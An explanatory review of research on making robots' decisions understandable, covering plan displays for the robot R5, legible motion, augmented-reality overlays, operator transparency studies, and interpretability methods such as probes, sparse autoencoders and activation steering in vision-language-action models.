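Overlays show information at the place in the room where it applies. Walker, Phung and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual, Augmented, and Mixed Reality for Human-Robot Interaction*, surveyed 175 papers and described overlays that show a robot's heading, destination, planned path, battery level and laser readings. For the medicine robot, an overlay could mark the supposed drop with a red line on the floor. The owner would see that the line follows the edge of the rug, and could recognise the mistake without understanding plans or sensors.

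To draw the line in the right place, the system has to track the display's position relative to the robot. Printed markers are a cheap way to do this, while motion-capture cameras are precise but expensive and mostly used in laboratories. Projectors can show the line without a headset, but bright light washes out the image and people walking past block it. See-through headsets leave both hands free but can show images in only a narrow part of the wearer's view.

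### Explaining only the difference

R5's feed reports everything, whatever the onlooker already knows. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) present a system for users of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. It instead explains only the point where the user's understanding of the situation differs from the robot's model.

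Suppose the user asks, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" A language model picks out the action and the object, and then the system searches the robot's records in four steps:

1. It looks for the object in a database of things the robot knows. If nothing matches, as with a toy pineapple, the robot explains that it does not know the object.
2. It checks whether the robot can perform the action right now. If so, the robot explains that nothing prevents it.
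3. It looks for the object among those the robot has located in the room. If the cup is missing, the robot explains that it has not found it.
4. It checks whether the action is one the robot knows but can't yet perform. If so, the robot gives the missing condition, for example that it must hold the thermos before it can pour. If not, it explains that it has no training for the action.

The search stops at the first mismatch, so the user hears one relevant fact. The robot does not need a complete model of the user's beliefs, because it can learn the relevant ones from the question.

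The user can also correct the robot. If it refuses to open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as open, the user can answer, "But the drawer is actually closed!", and the system changes its record. Users can correct facts about the present scene this way, but teaching the robot new objects or skills often takes an expert. Correcting the robot also relies on the user being right. The owner of a medicine robot could mistakenly tell it that the floor ahead is flat when it is at the top of a staircase.

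Besch and colleagues tested the explanations and suggested remedies on 40 recorded situations, running each one three times. The explanations were always correct when the robot had failed to locate an object, and correct 78.8% of the time when a condition for an action was missing. A model that received only the camera image and a general description of the robot did considerably worse on all the tests, which suggests that much of the system's accuracy came from the robot's own records. Nobody has yet tested whether the system helps its intended users.

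Many of the errors occurred because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of unusual names, accuracy rose to 92.4%.

### Movements that reveal the goal early

A robot can also show where it is going by the way it moves. In *Legibility and predictability of robot motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion. A movement is legible if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer it early, and predictable if it matches what a person who knows the goal would expect, which is usually the shortest path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring targets. A straight line is predictable but ambiguous,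 while a path that curves away from the other target is longer but more legible.

The formula for the legibility of a path ξ is

*L*(ξ) = ∫ P(*G* | ξ₀→ₜ) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

with both integrals running from the start of the movement to its end at time *T*. Here ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path that an onlooker has seen by time *t*, and *G* is the robot's true goal. P(*G* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability that the onlooker would give to *G* at that moment. The weight *f*(*t*) makes early moments count for more. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses *T* − *t*, which shrinks to zero as the robot arrives. Dividing by the total weight makes *L* an average between 0 and 1.

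The onlooker in the formula is a mathematical model that expects robots to be efficient. For each possible goal *g*, it calculates a score, which *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) writes out as

score(*g*) = exp(−*C*(path so far) − *C*(best path from here to *g*)) / exp(−*C*(best path from the start to *g*))

where *C* is the cost of a path, such as its length. If the robot has taken no detour on its way to *g*, the score is 1, and any detour lowers it. Dividing the score of the true goal by the sum of all the scores gives the probability, provided that every goal seemed equally likely at the start.

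For example, a robot's gripper might reach for the right-hand one of two cups that are 20 centimetres apart and 40 centimetres in front of it. If the model scores each cup using path length in units of ten centimetres, then halfway along the straight path the right cup scores 1 and the left 0.645, which gives the right cup a probability of 61%. If the gripper is ten centimetres further to the right at that point, the scores are 0.645 and 0.206, and the probability rises to 76%. The whole path is then about 11% longer. Dragan and colleagues add a penalty for length to keep the robot from taking ever wider detours to make its goal clearer.

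The result depends on the unit of length, which determines how strongly the imagined onlooker reacts to a detour. In centimetres, the straight path would already give 99%, and the detour would seem pointless. Only experiments with people can show how strong a reaction is realistic. *SLOT-V* (2022) points out that several methods rely on hand-made observer models. It also describes a version of the formula that accounts for the onlooker's viewpoint, since a swing that is obvious from the front may be hard to see from the side. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the method to several observers.

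There is evidence that legible motion helps people. In a later experiment by Dragan's group, participants had to act on their prediction of a robot arm's goal. Legible movements made the robot seem easier to interpret and the collaboration more fluent, according to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026). *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) adapts the idea to robots that help people carry out their own goals. The robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is.

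Legible motion needs no screen, but it conveys little besides the robot's goal, and only to someone who already knows the possible goals. Walker and colleagues note that a cluttered room may also leave no space for the detour a robot takes to make its goal clear.

### Controllers whose parts have no names

R5's feed is readable because a person divided the robot's behavior into parts and named them, but the names can mislead. Detect Human responds to something warm near an obstacle, and Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson acknowledge that an animal would also trigger it. If a dog walks past, the display lights up "Detect Human", even though the robot's sensors can't establish that a human is there. A label such as "Check warm object" would give an onlooker a more accurate picture.

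The feed also covers only the planner. Instinct can hand a task to a separate program, such as one that calculates a route. The feed then shows that the action is in progress, but not how the program chose the route, unless someone has built reporting into that program too.

Besch and colleagues' system depends on human meanings in the same way, as the cabinet with the product name shows. The robot has a record for a microwave, with a state that translates into English, so the system can explain that the robot believes the microwave is closed.

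An end-to-end neural network has no such labelled parts, so a server that received every number inside it could not replace them with names. Some robots combine the two designs by using a network to choose among named skills such as "grasp cup". A viewer like ABOD3 could show which skill is running on such a robot, but not why the network chose it. Other networks write out a plan in words before the robot moves, but those words are also network output and may not match the process that produces the movement.

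## Does seeing a robot's decisions help people understand it?

In the Bath group's two 2017 experiments, people understood the robot R5 much better when they could see a live display of its plan. Experiments with other robots and displays have given more mixed results.

### R5 on video and in a science centre

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson filmed R5 for about five minutes as it moved around a pen and a researcher interacted with it. They sent 22 people the plain video and another 23 a version that also showed R5's drives in ABOD3, the plan viewer. The two groups had similar numbers of programmers and an even mix of men and women.

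Afterwards, everyone explained in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed, why it stopped every so often and what the person in the video was doing. One researcher, who did not know which video each person had watched, scored each answer 0 if inaccurate, 1 if partly accurate and 2 if accurate.

The second experiment took place over three days at a science centre in Bristol. Visitors watched the real robot for at least three minutes and then filled in the same questionnaire on paper. A large monitor in front of the pen showed the plan during some periods and was switched off during others. The results cover 55 adults.

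| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Standard deviation | 1.42 | 2.08 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

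To compare the gains with those from other studies, it helps to express them in standard deviations:

*d* = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) / *s*

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores without and with the display, and *s* is the standard deviation pooled across both groups. This gives 1.53 / 1.79 = 0.86 for the video and 1.63 / 1.78 = 0.92 for the science centre. If the scores followed bell curves, a random person who had seen the display would outscore a random person who had not about 73% of the time.

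The gains are unlikely to be due to chance (p-values of 0.0065 and 0.0013), but their size is less certain because the groups were small. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 2.6 points for the video and 0.7 to 2.6 for the science centre.

No second person marked the answers, so it is unclear how often two markers would have agreed. An answer that borrowed a word from the display, such as "roam", could also have shown the marker which group the person was in. At the science centre, visitors' groups depended on when they came, and those who saw the display were on average eight years younger and more often had a science or engineering degree.

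The maximum score in the second experiment is also unclear. In the video study, the researchers dropped the question about stopping, which was ambiguous because R5 also pauses briefly to scan its surroundings. That left three questions and a maximum of 6 points. For the science centre, they reworded the question to ask about stops when all the lights go out, and counted the answers towards the score. Four questions would make the maximum 8, but the published table still gives 6. The average score with the display was therefore either 59% or 44% of the available points, though the effect size is the same either way.

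### What people still got wrong

Many people who saw the display still misunderstood R5. Among the participants with science or engineering degrees, one thought the robot was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket, and another thought it was looking for certain colours. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson noticed that people often thought R5 had more complicated aims and abilities than it does. They suggest that people made up a plausible explanation from objects in the pen and what they already knew about robots.

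People could miss the answer even when the display showed it. ABOD3 lit up the Sleep drive whenever R5 was motionless with its lights off, but only one of the people who watched the video with the display connected the two. At the science centre, six of the 55 visitors answered the reworded question correctly.

In the video study, the display also made people more likely to say the robot was thinking (p = 0.050). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought seeing the mechanism would discourage people from describing R5 like a person. They suggest that people assume that moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. But the difference was much smaller at the science centre and could easily have been chance (p = 0.50). Ratings of R5's intelligence hardly changed in either experiment.

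The experiments also don't show which part of the display helped. The viewer shows the drives' names as well as when each one is running. Someone who reads "Detect Human" on a screen can answer a question about the robot's task without following the plan. A third group given a printed list of the drives would have shown how much the live highlighting adds.

### The phone app

In 2019, Rotsidis and colleagues tested the phone version, ABOD3-AR, on 45 visitors to an arts centre. All watched R5 for at least three minutes, 22 with the app and 23 without. The main hypothesis was that the app would give people a more accurate mental model of the robot.

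The study does not test this hypothesis properly, because it reports no accuracy scores. Rotsidis and colleagues asked people what they thought the robot was doing, but published only seven randomly chosen answers from each group. Some app users gave clearly better answers, such as that R5 was exploring and trying to detect humans, while one visitor without the app wrote that it was "processing data". However, one visitor from each group thought R5 was occasionally taking pictures, which it cannot do. These fourteen unscored answers can't support the researchers' conclusion that the app significantly improves understanding.

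App users in the study rated R5 as more alive, livelier and friendlier on five-point scales, three of the 11 ratings in the results table. If the app had no effect and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" difference among 11 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0045. Only the liveliness rating is below that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.002 when recalculated from the averages. It is also the easiest to explain, because the app shows R5 selecting actions even when it is standing still.

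Seventeen of 20 app users said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app. Rotsidis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.038 from a chi-squared test, which is an approximation. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.08. The result is fragile even with the original test, because one more yes from the group without the app would have raised the p-value to 0.077.

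The researchers suggest that the app reassured people by showing them that R5 has no recording equipment. However, one app user thought R5 was taking pictures, which is evidence against this explanation.

The paper also contains several errors. It first describes Group 1 as the app users, but switches to Group 2 in the results. It reports a test statistic of −0.692 for the "alive" rating, which would mean no significant difference, but the averages in its table give about 2.7. The introduction says the earlier ABOD3 research raised people's respect for the robot's intelligence, although neither of the 2017 experiments found a significant change. These look like writing mistakes rather than problems with the data, but they make the study weak support for any precise claim. The app had no effect on whether people thought R5 was thinking, so the result from the video study has now failed to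 recur twice.

Spoken announcements significantly improved people's understanding too, as Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson report in *Robot transparency* (2017).

### Does the display have to be live?

An online experiment with a simulated robot comes close to the comparison missing from the R5 studies. In *Improving HRI Through Robot Architecture Transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) asked 81 people to teach the robot the locations of three areas in a flat. Participants had to move a figure into the robot's view, type a command to make the robot follow it, lead the robot to an area such as the kitchen, and type another command to make it store the location.

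All participants first watched an eight-minute video about how the robot selects its behaviours and could see a diagram of those behaviours on the screen. For about half of them, the diagram updated live, showing the current sensor values, colouring each condition green or red depending on whether it was met, and enlarging the behaviour that was running. Some participants had also built the robot's behaviours beforehand, using menus and a step-by-step tutorial.

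| Group | People | Taught all three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Static diagram | 20 | 65% |
| Live diagram | 21 | 81% |
| Static diagram and programming | 20 | 60% |
| Live diagram and programming | 20 | 60% |

The live diagram did not significantly improve scores on a multiple-choice test about how the robot works, but programming did (p = 0.006), especially on questions about behaviours. People with only the static diagram averaged 39%. Each question had three options, so guessing would give about 33%, and they had evidently learned little from the long introduction.

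This result doesn't contradict the R5 experiments. In those, people without the display received no explanation of the plan, while here even the comparison group had a diagram and a video. Seeing the names and structure of a plan may provide much of the benefit, and live highlighting may add less. The test may also have missed what people learned from the live diagram. Hindemith and colleagues suspect this because people with the live diagram reached the goal more often (17 of 21, against 13 of 20). But that difference could easily be chance, and the live diagram brought no such advantage to people who had also done the programming.

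People who succeeded knew more about the robot than people who failed. Hindemith and colleagues infer that knowledge improves interaction. But they tested knowledge afterward, so people may also have learned how the robot works by getting it to do what they wanted.

Some displays may help only after people are familiar with the robot. In a 2023 experiment with a navigating robot, an augmented-reality display of the robot's intentions and perception improved understanding among people who had already watched the robot once without the display. Nobody watched twice without the display, so the second viewing may have helped as much as the display did.

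### Showing what a robot can see

A display can also show something much simpler than a plan, such as the robot's field of view. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* tested four ways of marking this for Pepper, a humanoid robot whose camera covers only 54 degrees. People can see more than 180 degrees and tend to assume that a robot with eyes can too.

In the experiment, 41 people wearing augmented-reality headsets put together a model aeroplane. The parts and tools they needed lay on a table in front of Pepper. For each item, they had to judge whether Pepper could see it. If they thought so, they asked the robot to hand it over; otherwise they said they would fetch it themselves.

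| Marking | Correct judgements | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.7 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 5.3 |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.2 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 5.6 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 5.9 |

The blocks on the table worked best, probably because people did not have to work out where the robot's line of sight would meet the table. The percentages are consistent with one judgement per person for each design, so 95% means 19 of 20 people. People always judged the table designs last, so they had had some practice by then, although nobody had told them whether their earlier judgements were right. The paper also tests each design against a coin toss rather than against the unmarked robot.

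The panels were meant to block the view to either side, but the headset could only draw them half-transparent. Some participants mistook them for beams of light showing what Pepper could see, and concluded that it could see the objects that were hidden from it.

Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between designs. Without any marking, a third of their judgements were wrong, but they still rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7. People who are wrong about what a robot can see may therefore have no reason to look for a display that would correct them.

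### Displays for trained operators

Soldiers, ship's officers and other operators often supervise machines as part of their job. For them, the usual question is whether transparency helps them notice problems and decide correctly without adding too much work. Researchers in this field often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The SAT model sorts the information that a machine can give into three matching levels:

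| Level | Information | Example from a medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and plans | "I am taking tablets to the bedroom and have stopped." |
| 2 | Reasoning, including constraints | "My floor sensor reports a drop, and I must not drive off edges." |
| 3 | Predictions and uncertainty | "I will turn back in two minutes. The drop may be a false reading." |

An early test of the model found little benefit. Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers, as reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015). One group saw only the vehicle's current status, another also saw which parts of the surroundings helped or hindered it, and a third also saw predictions and uncertainty. The researchers expected awareness to increase with each level, but neither the students' answers to questions about the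 situation nor their workload differed significantly between groups.

On one of the trust questionnaires, trust increased over the session only in the group that saw the first two levels. It did not increase when the display also included predictions and uncertainty, perhaps because people who see a machine's uncertainty have less reason to trust it. The report's abstract still concludes that such displays could improve situation awareness, which the experiment did not show.

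*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis based on papers by van de Merwe and colleagues, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of machine and how well the display fitted into the operator's main screen, so the review does not show that more information is always better.

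The thesis also tested 34 ship navigators on a system that steers ships away from collisions. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. These were professionals, whereas most of the other experiments described here used students or members of the public, who may respond differently.

### Better decisions without catching more mistakes

An operator may benefit from a display and still not notice when the machine is wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A computer recommended one and was correct 75% of the time. In half the missions, the students also saw how it had calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery.

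When students could see the computer's calculations, they accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though the display contained evidence that it was wrong. For instance, when the computer had left rain on a vehicle's route out of its calculations, the rain symbol was missing from its graph.

The paper uses two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people distinguish good advice from bad from how readily they agree:

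*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of correct advice a person accepts, *F* is the share of wrong advice they accept, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher *d*′ means the person is better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a lower *c* means they accept advice more readily. The table uses made-up numbers that follow the pattern of the results.

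| | Without calculations | With calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (*H*) | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (*F*) | 40% | 40% |
| Ability to distinguish (*d*′) | 1.09 | 1.53 |
| Tendency to agree (*c*) | −0.29 | −0.51 |
| Right decisions if 75% of advice is correct | 75% | 82.5% |
| Right decisions if 40% of advice is correct | 68% | 72% |

The person in the example makes more correct decisions when shown the calculations, but still accepts four in ten of the wrong recommendations. Because the gain comes entirely from accepting correct advice, it shrinks as the machine becomes less reliable. An operator whose main need is to catch rare, dangerous errors might not benefit from the display at all.

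*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a less favorable earlier result, a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and left them worse at telling good advice from bad. The paper suggests that people do not always examine the extra information closely enough to check the advice, and that they may take a detailed display as a sign that the machine has done its work properly.

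The same experiment tested whether showing the computer's confidence helps. About half the students saw a label with each recommendation indicating that the computer was either 90% or 60% confident. When confidence was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the labels did not improve decisions overall.

### Understanding, liking and trust

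People sometimes prefer the option that teaches them less. In Hindemith and colleagues' experiment, the groups that programmed the robot learned more about it but rated the system harder to use. People who saw the robot as more human-like found the system easier to use but were less likely to reach the goal.

Science centre visitors who saw R5's plan reported being happy or excited more often than those who didn't, though the difference in reported emotions fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson suggest that people may enjoy having a robot's behaviour explained. If so, a display could be popular for reasons that have little to do with accuracy.

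Explanations and trust do tend to go together, but only weakly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies of AI systems and found an average correlation of 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The square of this correlation is about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the differences in trust. To put it another way, among people whose systems were in the more explainable half, about 56% would be in the more trusting half, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. (This assumes that both measures follow bell curves.)

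The studies covered many kinds of AI, so the average may not apply to robots. Two-thirds of them measured trust with surveys, which don't show whether people rely on the system at the right times.

Explanations can help people even when transparency and trust are only weakly correlated. Suppose half of a group own robots with a good floor sensor and half own robots with a bad one. An accurate display raises trust by one point among owners of the good sensor and lowers it by one point among owners of the bad one. The average change is zero, although the display has helped every owner. If trust rose by one point in both halves, the average would rise too, but the owners of the faulty robots would be in more danger. Studies that only measure whether transparency increases trust therefore can't show whether it improves trust calibration.

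In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people work with a robot that left the planned route during a virtual military mission. The robot explained to half of them what it was doing and why. The researchers also varied whether the new route turned out better or worse than the original plan.

Trust fell when the robot changed its route without an explanation, but remained stable when it explained the change. Explanations did not increase workload. The outcome also affected trust, in much the same way with and without an explanation.

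Whether people's trust should have stayed stable depends on the robot's reasons. If it left the route because of a real obstacle, a bad outcome could be bad luck, and the explanation prevented an unfair loss of trust. But a convincing explanation for a poor decision might preserve trust in the same way. To distinguish these cases, an experiment would have to include both good and bad reasons and test whether people trust the robot less when the reasons are bad.

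### How researchers measure transparency

These experiments measure different things, which is one reason why their results are hard to compare.

| Measure | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answers in people's own words | The 2017 R5 experiments | Depends on the marker, and people can copy words from the display |
| Multiple-choice test | Hindemith and colleagues | People can guess, and the questions may miss practical knowledge |
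| Judgements about what the robot can see | The Pepper experiment | Covers only one fact about the robot |
| Decisions about a machine's advice | The uninhabited vehicle experiment | People can do well by agreeing if most of the advice is correct |
| Ratings of how clear the robot seems | Angelopoulos and colleagues | People can feel that they understand when they don't |

The R5 video study shows how much people's sense of understanding a robot can differ from their tested understanding. Without the display, 68% of people said they understood what the robot was trying to do, but the group averaged only 1.86 out of 6 when tested. The display nearly doubled that score, but the share who said they understood rose only to 74%. At the science centre, both measures increased clearly. A researcher who had only asked people whether they understood would have concluded that the display worked at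 the science centre but not in the video study.

Angelopoulos and colleagues started with 64 statements when they built TOROS, their questionnaire on perceived transparency. People rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In a first experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The pictures varied in how well the robot explained itself and how legible and predictable its behaviour was. The team removed statements that overlapped or did not fit clearly into one group, which left 26.

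In a second experiment, 901 people watched a video of Pepper behaving in either a transparent or an opaque way, then responded to the 26 statements in English, German or Italian. Average scores for the two videos differed by almost two standard deviations. This shows that the questionnaire can detect a deliberately large difference, but not whether it can detect the smaller difference between two reasonable displays.

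Its three subscales are not fully distinct. In the picture experiment, giving the robot better explanations changed people's predictability scores more than making the robot more predictable did. The explanations accounted for about 12% of the variation in those scores that other factors left unexplained, compared with 7% for the robot's predictability. A robot could therefore score well on predictability because it explains itself well, even if people can't predict what it will do.

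Comparing scores across countries is risky too. The German version fitted the three-part structure less well than the other two, and people in different language groups seem to have used the scale differently. German participants gave the same robot higher scores than English-speaking participants did, but they may have responded differently to the translated statements rather than found the robot clearer.

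## Can developers look inside a robot run by a neural network?

Developers train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on recorded demonstrations instead of writing its goals down, so it has no named goals for a plan viewer to display. They can still read some facts out of the network and change the robot's behaviour by intervening inside it, but they can't yet get a list of the robot's goals.

### Why there is no goal to display

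Many VLAs have two parts. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the instruction, and an "action expert" turns the result into movements. In π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, the action expert has 18 layers. Each layer adds its own result to the numbers it receives and passes them on:

*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ)

where *z*ᵢ is the list of numbers entering layer *i* and *f*ᵢ is a calculation that the network learned in training. Researchers call these numbers activations. π0.5 plans 50 actions at a time and uses 1,024 activations per action in each layer of the action expert. That makes more than 900,000 numbers for one pass, and the model takes ten passes to refine a single batch of actions.

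None of the numbers inside the network has a label, and many of them change slightly with every new camera image. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) points out that engineers can inspect a conventional robot's models of motion and control, but when a vision-language-action (VLA) model fails, developers can only watch what it does and have no principled way to find out why.

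Researchers usually look for directions, which are particular weighted combinations of activations, instead of single activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis behind this search, that networks often represent a concept such as "fast" as one direction.

### Reading one fact with a probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind is linear:

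φ(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

To build a probe, developers record activations while the robot works, label each moment with the fact they care about, and calculate the weights *w* and constant *b* that best predict the labels. Then they test the probe on new recordings.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a probe on π0.5 to predict how much of a task remains. They didn't need people to label the data, because in a successful run of *T* steps the share remaining at step *t* is 1 − *t*/*T*. While the robot works, a monitor compares the probe's output *p* with the share that would normally remain:

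*s* = *p* − (1 − *t*/μ)

where μ is the average length of a successful run. If picking up a cup usually takes 20 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 15. If the probe's output is 0.6 at that point, *s* is 0.35, and the monitor raises an alarm if this exceeds a preset threshold.

In simulation, a randomly chosen failed run got a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one about 91% of the time. With the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, the monitor detected 64% of failures overall, but only 19% by the halfway point of the run. The probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per reading, about 1/20,000 of the time a large video-based monitor takes.

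Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how well the probe separated failed moments from normal ones on a real robot arm, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They report an average of 0.78 and conclude that the probe beat every alternative. Scores on the six tasks ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26, worse than guessing, for pouring coffee beans. The plain average of those six scores is 0.72, and an older method gets 0.76 on the same calculation, so the ranking depends on how one averages.

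A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. It also can't show that the network uses the information.

### Finding features nobody chose in advance

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features", without anyone specifying the features beforehand. For activations *h*, it calculates

*z* = TopK(*W*(*h* − *b*))

*ĥ* = *W*ᵀ*z* + *b*

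The matrix *W* converts the activations into a list of features four or eight times as long as the original. TopK keeps the largest entries, 64 in Grant and colleagues' version, and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from those 64, and training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the copy *ĥ* as accurate as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each often comes to represent a recognisable pattern.

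Developers then have to name the features. To find features for a concept such as opening, Grant and colleagues looked for those that were more active in tasks that involve opening something than in tasks that don't. They trained more than 520 autoencoders on five VLAs and matched features to 79 concepts, including "put", "bowl" and "stove".

These names can mislead, as "Detect Human" did on R5. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) separates general features, such as one active during grasping in many episodes, from memorised ones tied to particular objects, episodes or short stretches of movement. A feature named "bowl" might respond to a bowl anywhere, or only to one in the same place as in training. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) favours choosing features in advance, because developers can then check a reading against a known correct value.

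An autoencoder can also copy the activations accurately and still lose information needed to control the arm. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations over π0.5's 50 planned actions, which removed the difference between approaching an object and gripping it. The autoencoder's copy kept over 95% of the variation, but when they ran the robot on the copy, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%.

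Switching off a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. This is probably because several features carry the same concept, so a developer who finds one "bowl" feature hasn't found everything the network encodes about bowls.

### Steering

Developers can test whether a concept affects the robot by changing the activations and watching what happens. This is called steering. Häon and colleagues worked on the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

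FFN(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *w*ᵢ

Each vector *w*ᵢ makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely. The team collected vectors whose top words related to slowness, fixed their weights *f*ᵢ at a constant value while the robot ran, and left all the other weights alone. They did the same for "fast", "low" and "high". The existence of such vectors is notable because a VLA outputs only movement commands. The team estimated that training on robot data had converted less than a quarter of the model's vectors to predicting movements.

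In simulation, the "fast" vectors produced on average 27.73% more arm movement than the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from practically none to about 1.4 standard deviations, depending on the settings.

On a real UR5 arm, with ten runs per condition, steering with "low" gave the lowest paths when the robot carried a toy penguin, and steering with "slow" gave the smallest movements when it carried a toy seal. Steering with "high" or "fast" hardly differed from no steering. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, while the researchers calculated what the steered network would have commanded at each step.

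Steering worked better than adding the word "slow" or "low" to the instruction. This is good evidence that some word-like concepts influence the movements, but it doesn't explain why an unsteered robot did what it did.

### Replaying one task inside another

Grant and colleagues wanted to know whether a VLA moves towards an object or towards the place where the object stood in training. Steering one feature can't settle this, because in the training data the object and its place go together. They therefore replaced whole layers of activations, a method called activation injection:

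1. The robot completes task A, and the software records the activations at chosen layers at every time step.
2. The robot faces a different scene, B, with the instruction for task B.
3. At each step, the software overwrites the live activations with the recorded ones.
4. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researchers compare the robot's path with its normal paths for A and B.

The replacement formula is

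*H*ᴮ(*t*, ℓ) ← *H*ᴬ(*t*, ℓ) for each chosen layer ℓ

where *H*ᴬ(*t*, ℓ) holds the activations recorded at step *t* of task A. If the activations meant "pick up the target object", the robot might pick up B's object. If they meant "move to this point", it would repeat A's path.

The study appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised. It covers more than 420,000 runs, nearly all simulated. The table gives the injection results for the five VLAs. The third column leaves out near-ties, where the movement resembled both tasks about equally.

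| Model | Episodes | Followed the old task, near-ties excluded | Followed the old task, near-ties included | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 52.8% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0% |

For X-VLA and GR00T, the fourth column also uses fewer episodes and a different measure, based on the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions.

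Any large disturbance might make a robot fail the new task, so the researchers tested this by injecting random numbers of the same overall size into π0.5. The robot failed every time in the first test, but its movements resembled the old task no more often than chance.

They then repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm running π0.5. When they told the arm to put a plush toy in a bowl but injected activations recorded during block stacking, it went for the blocks in all 26 runs. When they told it to stack blocks and injected activations from the toy task, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 runs, and most of the failures happened because the soft toy was hard to grip. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task.

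Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it was during the recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper went to the old position, closed there and released at the recorded position. If a different block was in the way, the arm picked that up instead. If two blocks had swapped places, it smoothly stacked them in the wrong order.

### Fetching the soup, or repeating a path?

An onlooker who sees a robot lift a can of soup and drop it in a basket would say that it is fetching the soup. If so, the robot should still find the basket after someone moves it. But when Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. Both outcomes are consistent with a robot that goes to one fixed point, closes its gripper, goes to another fixed point and opens it. As long as nothing moves, the robot would behave the same way under either description,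 so success in a familiar scene doesn't show which is right.

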